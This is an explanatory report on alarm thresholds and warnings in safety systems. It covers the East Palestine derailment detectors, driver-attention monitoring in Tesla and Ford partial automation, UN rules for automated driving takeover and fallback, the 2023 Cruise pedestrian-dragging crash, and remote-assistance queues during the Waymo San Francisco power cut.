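| Salem | 10.9 miles | 103°F | Norfolk Southern's monitoring desk, at low priority |
| East Palestine | 19.2 miles | 253°F | The train crew, as a critical alarm |

Under Norfolk Southern's rules, a crew had to stop and inspect a bearing if it was between 170°F and 200°F above the air temperature, or if the two bearings on its axle differed by at least 115°F. If a bearing was more than 200°F above the air temperature, the alarm was critical and the crew had to remove the car from the train. The Salem reading was below all these limits, so the only people who could have acted on it were at a desk in Atlanta, and the message they received did not appear urgent.

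The critical alarm was the only warning the crew received at East Palestine. The engineer was already braking because of another train ahead when it came, and he braked harder. The crew's response was correct, but the car derailed before the train could stop.

The Salem reading was also probably too low. A trackside detector measures heat from the outside of a bearing, which can be much cooler than the inside. A security camera in Salem had recorded what looked like fire beneath the car as it passed. The NTSB concluded that the detector's reading did not reflect how serious the problem was and that the crew had not received adequate warning.

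The National Transportation Safety Board gave the failure of an overheated bearing as the probable cause of the 2023 Norfolk Southern derailment in East Palestine, Ohio. Its probable cause statement did not mention the alarm limits or any commercial motive for them, and most of the contributing factors concerned the tank cars and the emergency response. Norfolk Southern had an interest in avoiding stops, because a stopped freight train can block a main line while a crew member inspects it on foot. A commercial motive is therefore a reasonable inference, but a railway that cared only about safety would also have needed to set its limits above the temperature of a healthy bearing.

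### What a lower limit would have cost

If Norfolk Southern had required trains to stop when a bearing reached 100°F, the crew would have received an alarm at Salem, more than 20 minutes before reaching the East Palestine detector, and would almost certainly have found the bearing in time. But the rule would also have stopped trains for many other bearings between 100°F and 170°F, most of which would have completed their journeys safely.

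If the lower limit caused 20 extra stops a day across the network at $5,000 each (both figures are invented), it would cost $36.5 million a year. Norfolk Southern's own costs from the derailment exceeded $1 billion, so by the earlier rule for weighing needless alerts against misses, the lower limit would pay for itself if it prevented one such accident every 27 years. With 200 extra stops a day, it would have to prevent one about every three years. The railway could have estimated the number of extra stops from its stored detector readings without stopping any trains.

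A rule based on how fast a bearing heats up might have caught this one with fewer needless stops. Its reading rose 65°F between Sebring and Salem, while a bearing that always runs warm would show little change from one detector to the next. Norfolk Southern could also have required the desk to slow a train after a steep rise and stop it only after a second high reading.

Placing detectors closer together would have helped, even with the same alarm limits. If the bearing heated steadily after Salem, by about 8°F a mile, it passed 170°F less than nine miles later, roughly halfway to East Palestine. A detector there would have set off the alarm that requires the crew to stop, about ten miles before the derailment.

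In March 2023, the largest American freight railways agreed to stop trains for any bearing more than 170°F above the air temperature and to aim for an average of 15 miles between detectors on important routes. The temperature limit would have changed nothing at Salem, since Norfolk Southern already used it, but the spacing could have made a difference. By the same estimate, a detector 15 miles after Salem would have measured about 220°F and set off a critical alarm four miles before East Palestine, or about five minutes at 50 mph.

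## Attention warnings in partly automated cars, 2016 to 2026

A camera in Uber's test car filmed the operator looking at her phone, but nothing in the car warned her to look up. Many cars on sale today give such warnings while their partial automation is on. Partial automation, which engineers call Level 2, steers, accelerates and brakes for long stretches, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems.

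A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge whether the driver is attentive, and warns the driver if not. Like a ship's watch alarm, it monitors a person instead of a machine. The carmaker decides how long a driver may look away before the first warning, and what the driver must do to stop it. Both settings mattered in a fatal BlueCruise crash in San Antonio, Texas, in 2024. The driver looked at the road for one of the last five seconds before the crash, and the car classified him as attentive throughout.

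### Measuring attention by steering or by gaze

In the older method, a sensor measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel, and the car warns the driver if the sensor detects none for a set time. Torque is a poor guide to attention, because a driver who watches the road with a light grip may get a warning, while one who reads a phone and tugs the wheel now and then gets none. Drivers can also fool the sensor by hanging a weight on the wheel. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body, now includes this trick in its tests.

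The newer method uses a camera that faces the driver. Software estimates the driver's gaze direction from the eyes and head, then assigns it to a zone such as the windscreen or the central screen. Like Uber's improved tracking, a camera can reduce both nuisance warnings and missed ones, because it measures something closer to attention. But it measures only gaze direction, and a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else.

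Carmakers have both safety and commercial reasons to limit these warnings. Attentive drivers often look away to check a mirror or the speedometer, so a car that warned them at every glance would give mostly nuisance warnings. Drivers might then respond to fewer warnings, like the students in the cry-wolf experiments, or look for ways to defeat the monitor. Frequent warnings also make a feature harder to sell. In a statement quoted in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026), Ford called BlueCruise "a convenience feature" and said it had made careful choices to keep it safe and clear to use. Ford said in 2025 that 2.5 million vehicles had it.

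### Tesla's warnings

Tesla's Autopilot at first used torque on the steering wheel to judge whether drivers were engaged. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot crashed near Williston, Florida, killing its driver. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of that trip and had detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, or about 1% of the time. In 2018, another Tesla driver was playing a game on his phone before a fatal crash in Mountain View, California. The NTSB then repeated an earlier request that six carmakers find a better measure of engagement than torque. It rates five of their responses acceptable and one unacceptable.

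Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system, also requires constant supervision. Bishop (2023), in *NHTSA looking into Tesla's possible removal of FSD alerts for some drivers*, reported that a Twitter user had proposed ending its alerts to keep hands on the wheel for drivers who had used it for more than 10,000 miles. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, agreed and promised an update. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety in the United States, looked into the plan.

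A rule that removes warnings based on mileage would take them away from the drivers who have had the most time to become complacent. According to the NTSB, people learn to trust partial automation on roads that it usually handles well, and then stop watching. The car in the San Antonio crash had 11,970 miles on it, and the evidence suggests that its owner understood how BlueCruise worked. The argument for a mileage rule is that experienced drivers know the system's weaknesses and need fewer reminders, but a rule based on each driver's record of watching the road would make more sense.

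In December 2023, after a long NHTSA investigation of Autopilot crashes, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States. A software update made visual alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers turned on automatic steering. It could also suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention, and tugging the wheel would not lift the suspension. In April 2024, after more crashes in updated cars, NHTSA opened a second inquiry into whether the update was adequate. The agency noted that drivers could easily reverse part of it.

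In 2024, Tesla's Full Self-Driving began to measure attention mainly with a camera in the cabin, using steering-wheel torque as a backup when the camera could not see the driver's eyes properly. Attentive drivers no longer had to keep tugging the wheel, whatever their mileage.

Between 2016 and June 2026, NHTSA opened nearly 50 special investigations into Tesla crashes linked to driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that on 10 September a Democratic member of the House of Representatives called on the agency to act on misuse of Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Sleep should be one of the easier kinds of inattention for a camera to detect, because the eyes stay closed instead of flicking back to the road. If a driver can sleep for long with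 the system on, either the monitor is failing to recognise closed eyes or the system is escalating too slowly after the first warning.

Crash counts cannot show which carmaker's warnings work best, because carmakers learn of crashes in different ways. Under a federal reporting order, Tesla reported 2,439 crashes and other incidents involving Level 2 systems between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35. Tesla learns of most of its crashes from data that its cars transmit, while Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum two weeks after it happened.

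### Ford's warning sequence

BlueCruise has a hands-required mode, which works on most roads with clear lane markings, and a hands-free mode, which works only on mapped highways that Ford calls Blue Zones. In the hands-required mode, the first warning comes after 15 seconds without torque on the steering wheel. A camera on the steering column monitors gaze in both modes. The table gives the gaze warnings on the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the model involved in both fatal crashes.

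| Driver's gaze | What the car does |
|---|---|
| On the instrument panel for 5 seconds | Shows a visual warning there |
| On any other zone away from the road for 5 seconds | Shows a visual warning and sounds a chime |
| Still on the instrument panel 3 seconds after the visual warning | Adds a chime |
| Still away from the road | Adds a continuous sound and an alert that the driver can feel |
| Still away from the road after that | Brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines |

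This escalation is reasonable for a driver who has collapsed or stares continuously at a phone, since each stage is harder to ignore and the last does not require the driver to act. But a single forward glance of at least 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer. The car required a longer look only in unusual cases, such as when an alert came while the driver was looking at the floor.

A driver who repeatedly looks at a screen for 1.6 seconds and then at the road for 0.2 seconds is looking away 89% of the time (1.6 / 1.8). The timer never passes 1.6 seconds, so the driver never gets the first warning. The driver would also get no warning after looking away for 4.8 seconds between 0.2-second glances at the road, which is 96% of the time. At 75 mph, the car travels about 530 feet in 4.8 seconds.

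A 0.2-second glance at the road is as weak a sign of attention as one press of a watch alarm's button. A quick reset spares drivers a late, pointless chime when they have returned their attention to the road, but Ford could have kept the five-second limit and still required a longer look before the timer restarted.

### San Antonio, 24 February 2024

At 9:48 p.m. a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10. The Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph, and neither the car nor its driver braked or steered. The Honda's driver died. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had changed lanes to avoid the Honda shortly before.

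The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station on the central screen. The car gave him two visual and audible alerts to look at the road, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. Each came after he had looked away continuously for at least five seconds, and neither led to a stronger alert. The car recorded his gaze in detail for the last five seconds before the crash. The distances below are calculated from the impact speed.

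| Seconds before impact | Where the driver looked | Duration | Distance to the Honda at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 550 ft |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 390 ft |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 350 ft |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 175 ft |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 130 ft |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 20 ft |

He looked away for four of the five seconds, or 80% of the time, not far from the 89% in the example. Each forward glance was long enough to reset the timer, so the car gave no alert in those five seconds.

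A limit on single glances would not have caught this pattern either, unless it was very short. NHTSA's design guidelines for in-car devices recommend that no glance away from the road last longer than two seconds. A 2006 study of everyday driving gives that figure some support, finding that longer glances at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. The study is cited in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group. All three of the driver's glances at the screen were shorter than two seconds, and the danger came from repeating them with hardly any time on the road in between.

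Laboratory studies that the NTSB reviewed help explain why the forward glances were of so little use. When half the road scenes in an experiment contained a hazard, people could often spot one in less than half a second, but when only 1% did, people given brief views missed obvious hazards in 57% of trials. A stopped car on a nearly empty highway is much closer to the 1% case. In a driving simulator, people took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard just after looking inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds after glances shorter than 1.1 seconds.

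Even with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver would have covered about 165 feet before braking and needed a little over 200 more to stop. By this rough calculation, he had to notice the Honda about 3.4 seconds before impact, during the first of the three forward glances, to stop in time. After that, he could only have slowed down or tried to steer around it.

The NTSB estimated that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before the crash. This is probably too high, because the alert 29 seconds before the crash followed a long glance that happened mostly before that period. The data still show that he looked away for at least 10 of the 30 seconds, which is far too long at 75 mph.

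The second alert came eight seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash. It apparently got the driver to look up, but he soon returned to the screen, and the brief look was enough to clear the alert. The car gave this alert at the same strength as the first, only 21 seconds earlier. A counter like the one in the OPC alarm model could have made the second alert stronger or required a longer look at the road.

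The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, which resulted from relying too much on the automation. A contributing factor was the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas standard for presuming impairment, which may explain why he had stopped there.

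### Philadelphia, 3 March 2024

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Hyundai Elantra on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had apparently stopped to help the driver of a broken-down Toyota Prius, and both died. The Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. Investigators estimated its driver's blood alcohol level at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, around twice the legal limit of 0.08. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026.

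The Ford's monitor gave the driver one alert, 26 seconds before the crash. Throughout the last five seconds, it registered her as looking at the road, with high confidence. But a picture the camera took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel.

Investigators recreated her position in another Mach-E. When the test driver looked straight at a phone held there, the monitor consistently classified him as looking at the windscreen. The camera pointed at his face from the steering column, so it could not capture what was between his eyes and the road. The timer never started, so a shorter one would not have helped. Ford also did not design this monitor to detect drowsiness or impairment.

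Because the NTSB could not examine the driver's phone, it found only that the monitor "would have permitted" her to use the phone without an alert. It attributed the crash to alcohol impairment, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction and overreliance on the system. It listed her speed as a contributing factor, along with Ford's failure to limit speed properly while BlueCruise was on.

### Why the cars did not brake

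BlueCruise uses adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for traffic ahead. Ford had designed it so that, above 65 mph, it would not slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors had never registered as moving. Both cars were going faster than that. The owner's manual warned that adaptive cruise control was not a collision avoidance system, but did not mention the 65 mph rule.

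Like Uber, Ford told investigators it worried that false alarms could make its cars brake for no reason and endanger nearby traffic. Radar is good at measuring movement but can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car. At higher speeds a car has to detect objects from further away, where the software is more likely to pick the wrong target. Ford said it balanced these risks and believed its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry.

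In terms of the earlier rule for when an alert is worth raising, Ford's argument is that at high speed a detection is less likely to be real and a needless response is more harmful. But failing to respond to a stopped car is also much more dangerous at high speed. In a study cited by the NTSB, the probability of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76% for an impact at 74 mph and less than 1% at 39 mph. Without figures for how often the sensors mistake other objects for stopped cars, it is hard to know whether 65 mph was a sensible limit.

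Ignoring stationary vehicles might be acceptable if the driver reliably sees them, but Ford's monitor accepted 0.2 seconds of looking at the road as proof of attention. As in Uber's car, each rule had a reason, but together the rules left almost no protection. Ford could have limited hands-free driving to 65 mph instead of 80, although this would have annoyed drivers on highways where traffic moves faster. It could also have shortened the permitted glance away from the road above 65 mph, which would have affected attentive drivers very little.

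Two separate functions, forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, could still have responded. Drivers could turn off only the emergency braking, which then stayed off until the next time the car started, and BlueCruise kept working without it. Neither driver had turned it off, but the NTSB still asked Ford to require emergency braking whenever BlueCruise is on, because drivers may be paying less attention then.

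The Mach-E's emergency braking could activate only when combined radar and camera data reached the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. The collision warning had no such threshold. In Philadelphia, the combined system registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 seconds before impact, about 50 feet away, with a confidence of 0. The car ahead had swerved out of the lane shortly before. The Mach-E requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help even if it sounded. Part of the recording equipment failed in San Antonio, so investigators had no similar data from that crash.

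The NTSB explains this result by noting that false alarms are a greater concern for emergency braking than for a collision warning, because the car brakes hard. In Philadelphia the camera had not detected a threat, so the late detection probably came from the radar, and radar alone may not have been enough for the software to trigger braking. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence at high speed and at night. The board found the owner's manual unclear on this because it said both functions could detect vehicles up to the car's top speed but might perform worse at night.

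The NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond the capabilities of the Ford's collision warning and emergency braking. Ford's good results in published tests are consistent with this, because those tests used stationary cars as targets and speeds of no more than about 50 mph. A federal standard issued in May 2024 requires most new cars from September 2029 to avoid hitting a stationary car at up to 62 mph, and to at least start emergency braking at up to about 90 mph. The board calculated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stationary car at about 39 mph if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph.

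At 45 mph, the Philadelphia driver would have had a clear view for nearly eight seconds, adaptive cruise control could have slowed for stationary vehicles, and the other two functions would have been more likely to work. The car had a feature that adjusts cruising speed to the posted limit, but BlueCruise did not require drivers to use it, and they could set it to as much as 20 mph over the limit.

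### Stricter limits in Europe

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets stricter conditions for its top ratings than Ford's system met.

| | 2022 Ford Mach-E | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 s | Alert after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 s in total within 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 s | 2 s, for repeated short looks |
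| Phone at the top of the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected |

Under the Euro NCAP limits, a driver who repeatedly looks away for 1.6 seconds and then ahead for 0.2 seconds would reach the 10-second limit on total time looking away after about 11 seconds. In the San Antonio crash, the three-second limit would have triggered the last alert at least two seconds earlier. The limit on repeated looks might also have triggered an alert before the crash, but only if the driver had not looked ahead for two full seconds between his long glances away.

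These conditions are voluntary, since a carmaker can accept a lower rating. The European Union also has a law requiring distraction warnings in both manual driving and partial automation. It has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers partial automation in countries that apply the United Nations vehicle rules. A car must check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, that the driver's eyes are on the road, or both. It must give distinct warnings if the driver seems disengaged, and come to a complete stop if the driver still does not respond and take control. The regulation states that monitoring cannot directly detect a driver whose mind is elsewhere, and that drivers are likely to supervise a system less closely the better it works.

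Regulators are now considering when a car may omit one of these warnings, the request to put hands on the wheel. An April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), covers periods when the car withholds this request and would strengthen the monitoring and warnings for disengaged drivers. Withholding the request from a driver who is watching the road removes a nuisance warning but makes safety depend much more on the camera. According to meeting notes on GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring in an earlier draft but worried that more hands-off driving would make these systems too similar to fully automated ones.

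The United States had no performance standard for driver monitoring when the NTSB finished its Ford investigation in March 2026. The board, which can only recommend changes, asked NHTSA to require monitors that count repeated short glances, recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight, and space their alerts so that drivers look away as little as possible. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles, and separately called for better crash data from all Level 2 cars. It credited Ford for using a camera and for restricting hands-free driving to mapped highways, both improvements on the systems the board had examined in its earlier Tesla investigations.

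### Whether warnings change behaviour

Drivers respond to attention warnings, but they do not necessarily pay more attention afterwards. In an IIHS study that Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, 14 volunteers each drove a Tesla Model 3 for about a month, using a version of Autopilot that checked for torque on the wheel. The NTSB notes that drivers got a first warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 65 mph. They usually responded quickly, and the warnings escalated less often over the month.

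This could mean that the drivers had become more attentive or had learned to nudge the wheel in time. The frequent first warnings fit the second explanation better, because more attentive drivers would not have kept setting them off. Some warnings were nuisance alarms that came while a driver had a hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. With only 14 drivers and one type of car, the study cannot show how people respond to camera-based warnings.

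Other research that the NTSB reviewed casts doubt on whether warnings alone are enough. Several studies found that drivers look away for longer, or use phones and other devices more, with partial automation on than when they drive themselves. Reagan and colleagues (2025) compared two systems from the same carmaker and found considerably more of these distractions with the newer one, which steered for longer without interruption. In a 2024 IIHS survey, owners of cars from three manufacturers thought it was safer to do other things while the system was on. The share who were comfortable treating it as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across manufacturers.

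Gaze warnings also cannot help drivers who see the hazard but expect the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues observed such drivers in 2018. Because these drivers are already watching the road, even a perfect gaze monitor would not alert them.

The NTSB therefore favours designs that keep drivers involved before any warning becomes necessary. One such design lets the driver and the car share the steering, so the driver can make small corrections without switching the system off. Fuchs and colleagues (2024) found that shared steering made the car hold its lane less precisely but kept drivers more engaged. It helps only in systems that require hands on the wheel, so it would not have helped either of the Ford drivers in hands-free mode.

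## Driverless fallback and calls for remote help, 2020 to 2026

Tesla and Ford designed their warnings for drivers who were supposed to be watching the road. An automated driving system also monitors the road, so the person in the driver's seat may read or watch a film until the car issues a takeover request. If that person does not respond, or if nobody is in the seat, the car has to perform a fallback by itself, usually a controlled stop.

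Stopping is not always safe, and a stopped car may need help to move again. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then moved again with her underneath. In December 2025, a power cut in the same city caused so many Waymo taxis to send help requests to remote staff at once that some waited in traffic for a reply.

### Takeover requests under UN Regulation 157

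In June 2020, the UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 157 for cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane. The regulation first allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes. Engineers call this kind of system Level 3 automation, in which the car does all the driving in limited conditions but a person must stay available to take over.

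The car therefore checks that the driver is available, which is a looser standard than requiring the driver to watch the road. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, the car issues a takeover request. It also looks for signs that the driver is awake, such as blinking, a deliberate movement or use of the controls. If it has not detected at least two kinds of sign within the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the driver still shows no sign of being available after 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

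Other requests arise from events on the road or in the car itself. A planned event is one known in advance, such as the exit where the driver will leave the motorway. The car must issue the request early enough that it can stop before the exit if the driver does not respond. It must issue the request immediately when it detects a system fault or an unplanned event such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings.

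| Time since the request began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Strengthens the request and adds a signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts an automatic stop with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared |
| Once stopped | Switches the system off and does not move again without manual input |

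At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 to stop at the normal braking limit. The request for a planned exit must come at least 520 metres before the exit. An unplanned event may not leave that much room. If the sensors detect roadworks 250 metres ahead, the car would reach them in about seven seconds at full speed, so it has to slow down while the request is still active. It can also brake hard at any time for an imminent collision, and it can begin the automatic stop immediately after a severe fault.

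Ten seconds is enough for many drivers to resume control, but not all. In a 2017 simulator study, Eriksson and Stanton found that drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds when the situation was not urgent. A longer wait would spare slower drivers an unnecessary stop, but the car would keep driving towards something it may be unable to handle.

To end a takeover request, the driver has to take control, for example by steering, or by taking hold of the wheel while the car confirms that the driver is attentive. Pressing an acknowledge button is not enough, so the request is much harder to dismiss by reflex than a ship's watch alarm, which a single press resets.

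Under the original regulation, if the driver did not respond to a request, the car stopped in its own lane. The Honda that was hit in the San Antonio crash was also stationary in its lane. Hazard lights and gentle braking reduce the risk of being hit from behind, and a car that can change lanes may be able to reach the hard shoulder. But whether the stop is safe still depends partly on the drivers behind, some of whom may be using partial automation that does not respond to stationary vehicles at high speed.

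### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the same forum adopted rules that also cover cars with no driver. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) describes the rules as two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as European Union members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries including the United States, Canada and China, which must each decide whether and how to put it into national law.

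Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect only if no more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules would enter into force in roughly a month, which was too early for Regulation 185.

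The rules separate two types of automated driving feature, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. ADSF-1 requires a "fallback user" who can resume control on request, while ADSF-2 works without one. Before an ADSF-1 car hands over control, it must verify that the user is ready. If no user is available or the user doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", a safe and controlled state such as a stop.

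Under the rules, one test of readiness is whether the user has looked at "the driving task relevant area". An earlier draft had "a" instead of "the", which could have let a carmaker accept a look at any one relevant place. GlobalAutoRegs lists the zones in the accompanying guidance as the windscreen, side windows, mirrors and instrument display. The user may have to check one zone or several, depending on the feature and the situation. The car must also keep showing the information the user needs to take over, for example through dashboard colours or ambient lighting. A brief alert, like the chirp on the Royal Majesty, would not meet that requirement.

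Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have proposed changes to the handover provisions, which GlobalAutoRegs summarised in October 2026. The car would fall back to a stop, instead of starting a handover, when too little time remains for a safe one. It would also suspend activities such as watching a film as soon as the handover procedure starts. The user would have to be in a physical position to operate the controls, instead of having to touch the steering wheel, as the present provisions require.

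For cars without a fallback user, the main question is where to stop. The engineering body SAE objected to draft guidance that suggested a lower standard for one type of feature. SAE holds that both types must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules when they leave the conditions they can handle (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). But in a second paper (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), SAE points out that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place. A manufacturer therefore does not have to report a completed stop merely because the place was unsafe.

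The rules leave more of these choices to manufacturers than Regulation 157 does. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems Current State of Play* (2026) explains that manufacturers must justify their designs in a documented safety case instead of following fixed test procedures. This flexibility suits fallback because the best place to stop differs between a motorway and a city street. It also means two approved cars may behave differently in the same emergency. The working group that drafted the rules listed remote assistance as a topic to consider later, although many driverless cars already depend on it.

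### The Cruise crash of October 2023

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian near Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph before stopping again. She was seriously injured.

Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report to NHTSA. The taxi's collision detection subsystem classified impacts and set the car's response, which was to stay in place after some collisions and pull over out of traffic after others. The subsystem detected this impact but misclassified it as a side collision, which led the car to pull over.

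The engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had also lost track of the pedestrian, although her legs remained visible to a camera on the side of the car. The car stopped for the second time because it detected a problem with a wheel's movement, without recognising that a person was underneath. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without checking.

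Pulling over is often the right response to a minor side collision, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may be hit again or block an ambulance. The rule was dangerous because the software could apply it without first locating the person. If an object disappears from view just after a collision, that is a reason to suspect it is under the car.

The earlier rule for weighing a false alarm against a miss shows how low the probability of somebody being under the car had to be before the car should have moved. Suppose staying put needlessly costs $500 in delay and added risk, while dragging somebody costs $10 million (both figures are invented). Staying put is then the better choice whenever that probability exceeds 500 / 10,000,500, or about 1 in 20,000. The probability is far higher than that after the car has hit a pedestrian whom its sensors can no longer detect.

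In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. Regulation 157 has a stricter rule, under which a car that has come to an automatic stop cannot move again without manual input. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to give that input, so either software or a remote operator must decide when it is safe to move.

### Remote assistance as a queue

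In remote assistance, the car sends a question and some camera views to a person in an operations centre. The person might confirm that a road is closed or suggest a path around a parked lorry. The car still steers and brakes itself, unlike in remote driving, where the person controls it directly. A request for help is a takeover request sent to somebody outside the car, and each helper serves many cars.

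The number of helpers a fleet needs depends on how often its cars request help and how long each session lasts. In November 2023, Cruise told CNBC that its cars were in remote assistance sessions 2 to 4% of the time and that it had about one helper for every 15 to 20 cars. At those rates, a helper would be busy for between 30% of a shift (15 cars in sessions 2% of the time) and 80% (20 cars at 4%).

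Suppose a centre has ten helpers and each request takes one helper 30 seconds. Together they can clear 20 requests a minute. If 60 requests arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 40 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 requests are waiting, and a car that joins the end of the queue will wait 20 minutes.

The delay also outlasts the surge. If requests then drop to ten a minute, the helpers can reduce the backlog by only ten a minute, so clearing it takes another 40 minutes. To keep up with the surge, the company would have needed 30 helpers, ten-second answers, or two-thirds fewer requests. A real backlog would eventually stop growing, because a car that is already waiting does not usually send new requests, but by then most of the fleet might be standing still.

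Queues can form even when the helpers have enough capacity on average, because requests do not arrive evenly. Call centres estimate the resulting delay with a formula called Erlang C. For ten helpers whose answers vary in length but average 30 seconds, the formula gives an average wait of about 0.2 seconds at ten requests a minute and about 50 seconds at 19 a minute, which is still within their capacity. If a company saves money by keeping its helpers almost constantly busy, even a small surge in requests can therefore cause long waits.

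These formulas assume that each car's request is independent of the others, but a single cause can make many cars need help and also cut them off from it. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district, and the company said that a large music festival had overloaded the wireless network it used to reach them. On 31 March 2026, a system failure stopped at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis on roads in Wuhan, China, according to local police.

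### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city, and Waymo taxis stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

Waymo explained the stoppages in a blog post three days later. It had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote helper. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday. The power cut caused a sharp rise in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog delayed some answers and added to congestion. Waymo did not state in the post how many cars waited or for how long.

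The company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. If a fleet grows tenfold and one power cut affects all of it, ten times as many cars may request confirmation in the same few minutes. A check that was harmless in early testing can therefore cause a traffic jam later without any change to the software.

During the power cut, Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in groups. This reduced the number of cars that could join the queue. Afterwards, it began updating the whole fleet with information about power cuts so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would improve its emergency procedures.

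Sending the cars data about a power cut is a better remedy than making them less cautious, because the data changes how likely it is that a traffic light that looks dark is really out. Suppose that 1 traffic light in 10,000 is out on a normal day, and that the cameras fail to detect a working light equally often (the numbers are invented). When a car detects no light, there is then only about a 50% chance that the signal is really out. If the car has data showing that 90% of the lights in the area have lost power, the chance rises to more than 99.99%, and most requests to confirm that the light is out become nuisance alarms. The car must still judge whether other drivers will take their turn, which the power-cut data does not show.

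In February 2026, Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote helpers on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one helper for every 43 cars, which may be plenty on a normal day. But if 600 cars in one city all requested help within a minute and each request took 30 seconds to answer, the last car would wait about four minutes, even if every helper worked only on that city.

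### Which cars to help first

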